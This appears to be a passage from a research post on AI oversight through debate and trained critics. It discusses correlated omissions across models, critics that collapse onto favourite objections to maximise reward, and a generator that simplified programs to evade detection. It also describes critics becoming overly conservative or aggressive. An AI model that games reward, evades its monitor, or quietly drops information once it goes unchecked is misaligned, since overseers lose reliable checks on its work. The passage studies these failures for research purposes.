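The essays that Kim and colleagues collected from five models are more direct evidence about omissions than wrong answers are. Each model covered about half of the arguments that people had made. Together the five covered 73.9%, but they would have covered about 97% if each model's omissions had been independent of the others'.

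Many debate experiments use the same model on both sides, which makes it most likely that both debaters will miss the same things. The risk is smaller when the judge and the opponent have a source. An opponent that reads the transcript can find the allergy there without relying on its own knowledge, but it may still overlook the allergy or consider it unimportant for the same reasons as the scribe.

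### Can a critic settle on a few favourite objections?

A critic trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, so its objections can become less varied for the same reasons that a chatbot's answers do. It gets as much reward for its hundredth objection about allergies as for its first. Suppose a critic can't tell which facts a particular note lacks, but objections about allergies succeed on 30% of notes and objections about doses succeed on 25%. The critic gets the most reward by always objecting about allergies.

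If the scribe learns from these debates to record allergies, objecting that they are missing stops working. A critic that is still training will then start objecting to missing doses, but a frozen critic won't. Even if the critic keeps training, the scribe might start leaving out allergies again once nobody objects, much as a GAN's generator can return to a mode it had left.

*RLAC* reports that the frozen critic's test cases became minor variations of earlier ones, so a critic's objections can narrow even without further training. The narrowing presumably came from the programs the critic was given, which the generator had made simpler to avoid detection.

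*ScholarPeer* (2026) measured how much AI reviews of scientific papers vary. Fine-tuned reviewers scored 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.43 for human committees, so reviews by the same system were nearly alike. This shows how narrow a trained critic can be, but not whether imitation or reinforcement learning caused the narrowing, since fine-tuning includes both. ScholarPeer's own system, which uses several agents to search the literature and question the paper, scored 0.31.

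Training can also change how often a critic objects. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics that became too conservative and encouraged the other model to keep its answers, and critics that became too aggressive and increased the risk of turning correct answers into wrong ones. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT also became more conservative, making fewer false claims but missing more bugs. A developer who measured only the share of objections that were valid would count that change as an improvement, even if the critic had stopped mentioning missing allergies.
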